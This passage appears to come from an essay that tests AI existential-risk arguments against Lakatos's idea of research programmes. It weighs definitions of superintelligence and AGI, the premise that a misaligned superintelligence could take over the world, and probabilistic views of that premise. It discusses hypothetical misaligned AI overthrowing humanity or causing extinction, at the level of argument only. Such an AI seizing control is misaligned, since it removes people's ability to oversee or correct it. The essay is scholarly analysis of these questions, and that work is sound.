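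The conditional also depends on what "it" means. *If anyone builds it everyone dies another semi outsider* reports that the book defines a superintelligence as a mind "much more capable than any human" at almost every kind of prediction and steering. Like Good's definition, this compares the AI with individual people, so an AI could qualify and still lose to humanity as a whole. Harms instead defines "it" as a misaligned superintelligence "capable of taking over the world". Collier replied that such an AI can take over the world by definition, but that some misaligned superintelligences might not be able to.

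With the book's definition, the takeover premise is a claim about the world that could be false. With Harms's, the premise is true by definition, and the open question is whether people can build an AI of that kind. Evidence that AI is improving at mathematics or programming doesn't settle that question. A defender who uses the book's definition to argue that superintelligence is coming and Harms's to argue that it would win skips the hardest step, which is showing that an AI that meets the first definition would also meet the second.

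Collier adds that no fixed level of intelligence is enough for world domination, because the outcome also depends on how people respond and what AI they have. If so, an AI's ability to take over the world is relative to its opponents, and the same AI might have that ability in 2027 but not in 2035.

### Probabilities instead of a core

The remaining view is that these are ordinary empirical premises. People assign them probabilities and revise those as they learn more, so neither "core" nor "belt" fits. Lawfare's December 2025 review of the book treats whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as an open question. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to break the AI risk debate into linked forecasting questions, chosen to be informative about the risk.

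Cappelen and colleagues responded as one would expect on this view when the philosopher Leonard Dung criticised their four survival stories. Dung pointed out that humanity might survive because well-behaved AIs restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add this as a fifth story and accepted that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve their estimate, but they doubt that the stories they left out would change the total much.

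But their definition of "extremely powerful" is harder to overturn. Asked to consider harms that build up slowly, they imagined fairly weak AIs causing human extinction over hundreds of years. They say this wouldn't count as a technical plateau, because the AIs were powerful enough to cause extinction. On this definition, no extinction caused by AI could show that AI needn't be extremely powerful to destroy us. So people who work with probabilities can still protect a claim by how they define its terms.

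A probability close to 100% can also look very much like a decision. If a result is five times more likely when a claim is false than when it is true, someone who was 99.9% sure of the claim drops only to 99.5%. After five independent results of the same strength, however, she should be down to

999 / (999 + 5⁵) ≈ 24%

Someone who holds the claim by decision would still hold it after one bad result. Only a run of bad results can distinguish that person from someone who holds it on the evidence, and nobody has yet collected even one result of this strength for the takeover premise.

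The language of probabilities better describes the positions of Carlsmith and of Cappelen and colleagues. The general claim fits Yudkowsky and Soares better, because they vary nearly everything else and express hardly any doubt about that claim.

### A premise that optimists share

A hard core is supposed to identify a research programme, but many AI optimists also accept the feasibility premise. Barnett and colleagues largely accept it, and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project were as confident as the concerned participants that very capable AI would arrive this century.

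A new proof or a longer time horizon supports the feasibility premise without favouring people who fear AI over people who are eager to build it. Astronomy had a similar case. Descartes held that a swirling fluid carries the planets round the Sun, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Newton held that gravity keeps them in their orbits. Both theories had the Earth going round the Sun, so evidence that it does couldn't favour either one.

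The worried and much of the public do disagree about whether superintelligence is feasible. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, most people are calmer than Yudkowsky because they don't really believe that anyone can or will build a superintelligence, not because they think it would be safe. Progress in AI may therefore alarm the public without changing the dispute among specialists, which is mostly about takeover, AI's goals and whether people would have time to correct mistakes.

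### Definitions that move

Some critics apply Lakatos's test to the target itself. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks:

1. For decades, many people treated Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, as the mark of human-level AI.
2. Once chatbots could do this informally, researchers said that the test had never been good enough and proposed others.
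3. When models did well on the new tests but disappointed many businesses, companies preferred definitions based on economic value.
4. In 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived, using a definition that doesn't require a body or autonomy.
5. Each change followed an embarrassment and predicted nothing new, so the programme is degenerating.

Grba (2025), an artist and researcher, makes the related complaint that speculation about AI comes partly from vague core assumptions and partly from commercial opportunism. Amodei has himself called AGI a marketing term.

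The reply is that researchers sharpened a vague idea as they learned from real systems what it had left out. A program that chats well but can't plan a journey shows that a machine can have one ability without the other, which nobody could have checked in 1950. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI separately on how well it performs and on how wide a range of tasks it can handle. An "expert" system, for instance, has to do at least as well as 90% of skilled adults. This standard is easier to test than "human-level", so a forecast that uses it is easier to refute.

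The history also supports the charge less than the numbered list suggests. OpenAI adopted its definition, about outperforming people at most economically valuable work, in its April 2018 charter. That was more than four years before it released ChatGPT, so disappointment with models of that kind can't have prompted the definition. Critics cited low scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 as a sign that the programme was in trouble. The best models scored only a few per cent in early 2025, but about a year later a Google model scored around 85%.

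It also matters whether a new definition lowers or raises the standard. Someone who predicted AGI by 2026 can rescue the forecast by lowering the standard, as the *Nature* definition would allow. Raising the standard after machines have met it makes that forecast harder to fulfil and instead rescues the sceptics' prediction that machines would never get there.

*Broad timelines* grants that its terms for transformative AI are vague, but finds no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. For example, a forecast of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs may depend mostly on how hard the last 1% are, and it wouldn't show when alignment has to be solved. This is a good reason to keep the vague question, but forecasters can also answer several precise ones, so that others can check their answers.

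The risk argument relies more on superintelligence than on AGI, and the definition of superintelligence has barely changed. In 1998 Bostrom described it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and both *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book define it in nearly the same way. The charge of shifting definitions is therefore weak against the feasibility premise. It is stronger against the takeover premise when defenders describe the dangerous AI as whatever can take over. They could answer the charge by settling on a list of tasks the AI can perform before anyone runs an exercise to see whether it wins.
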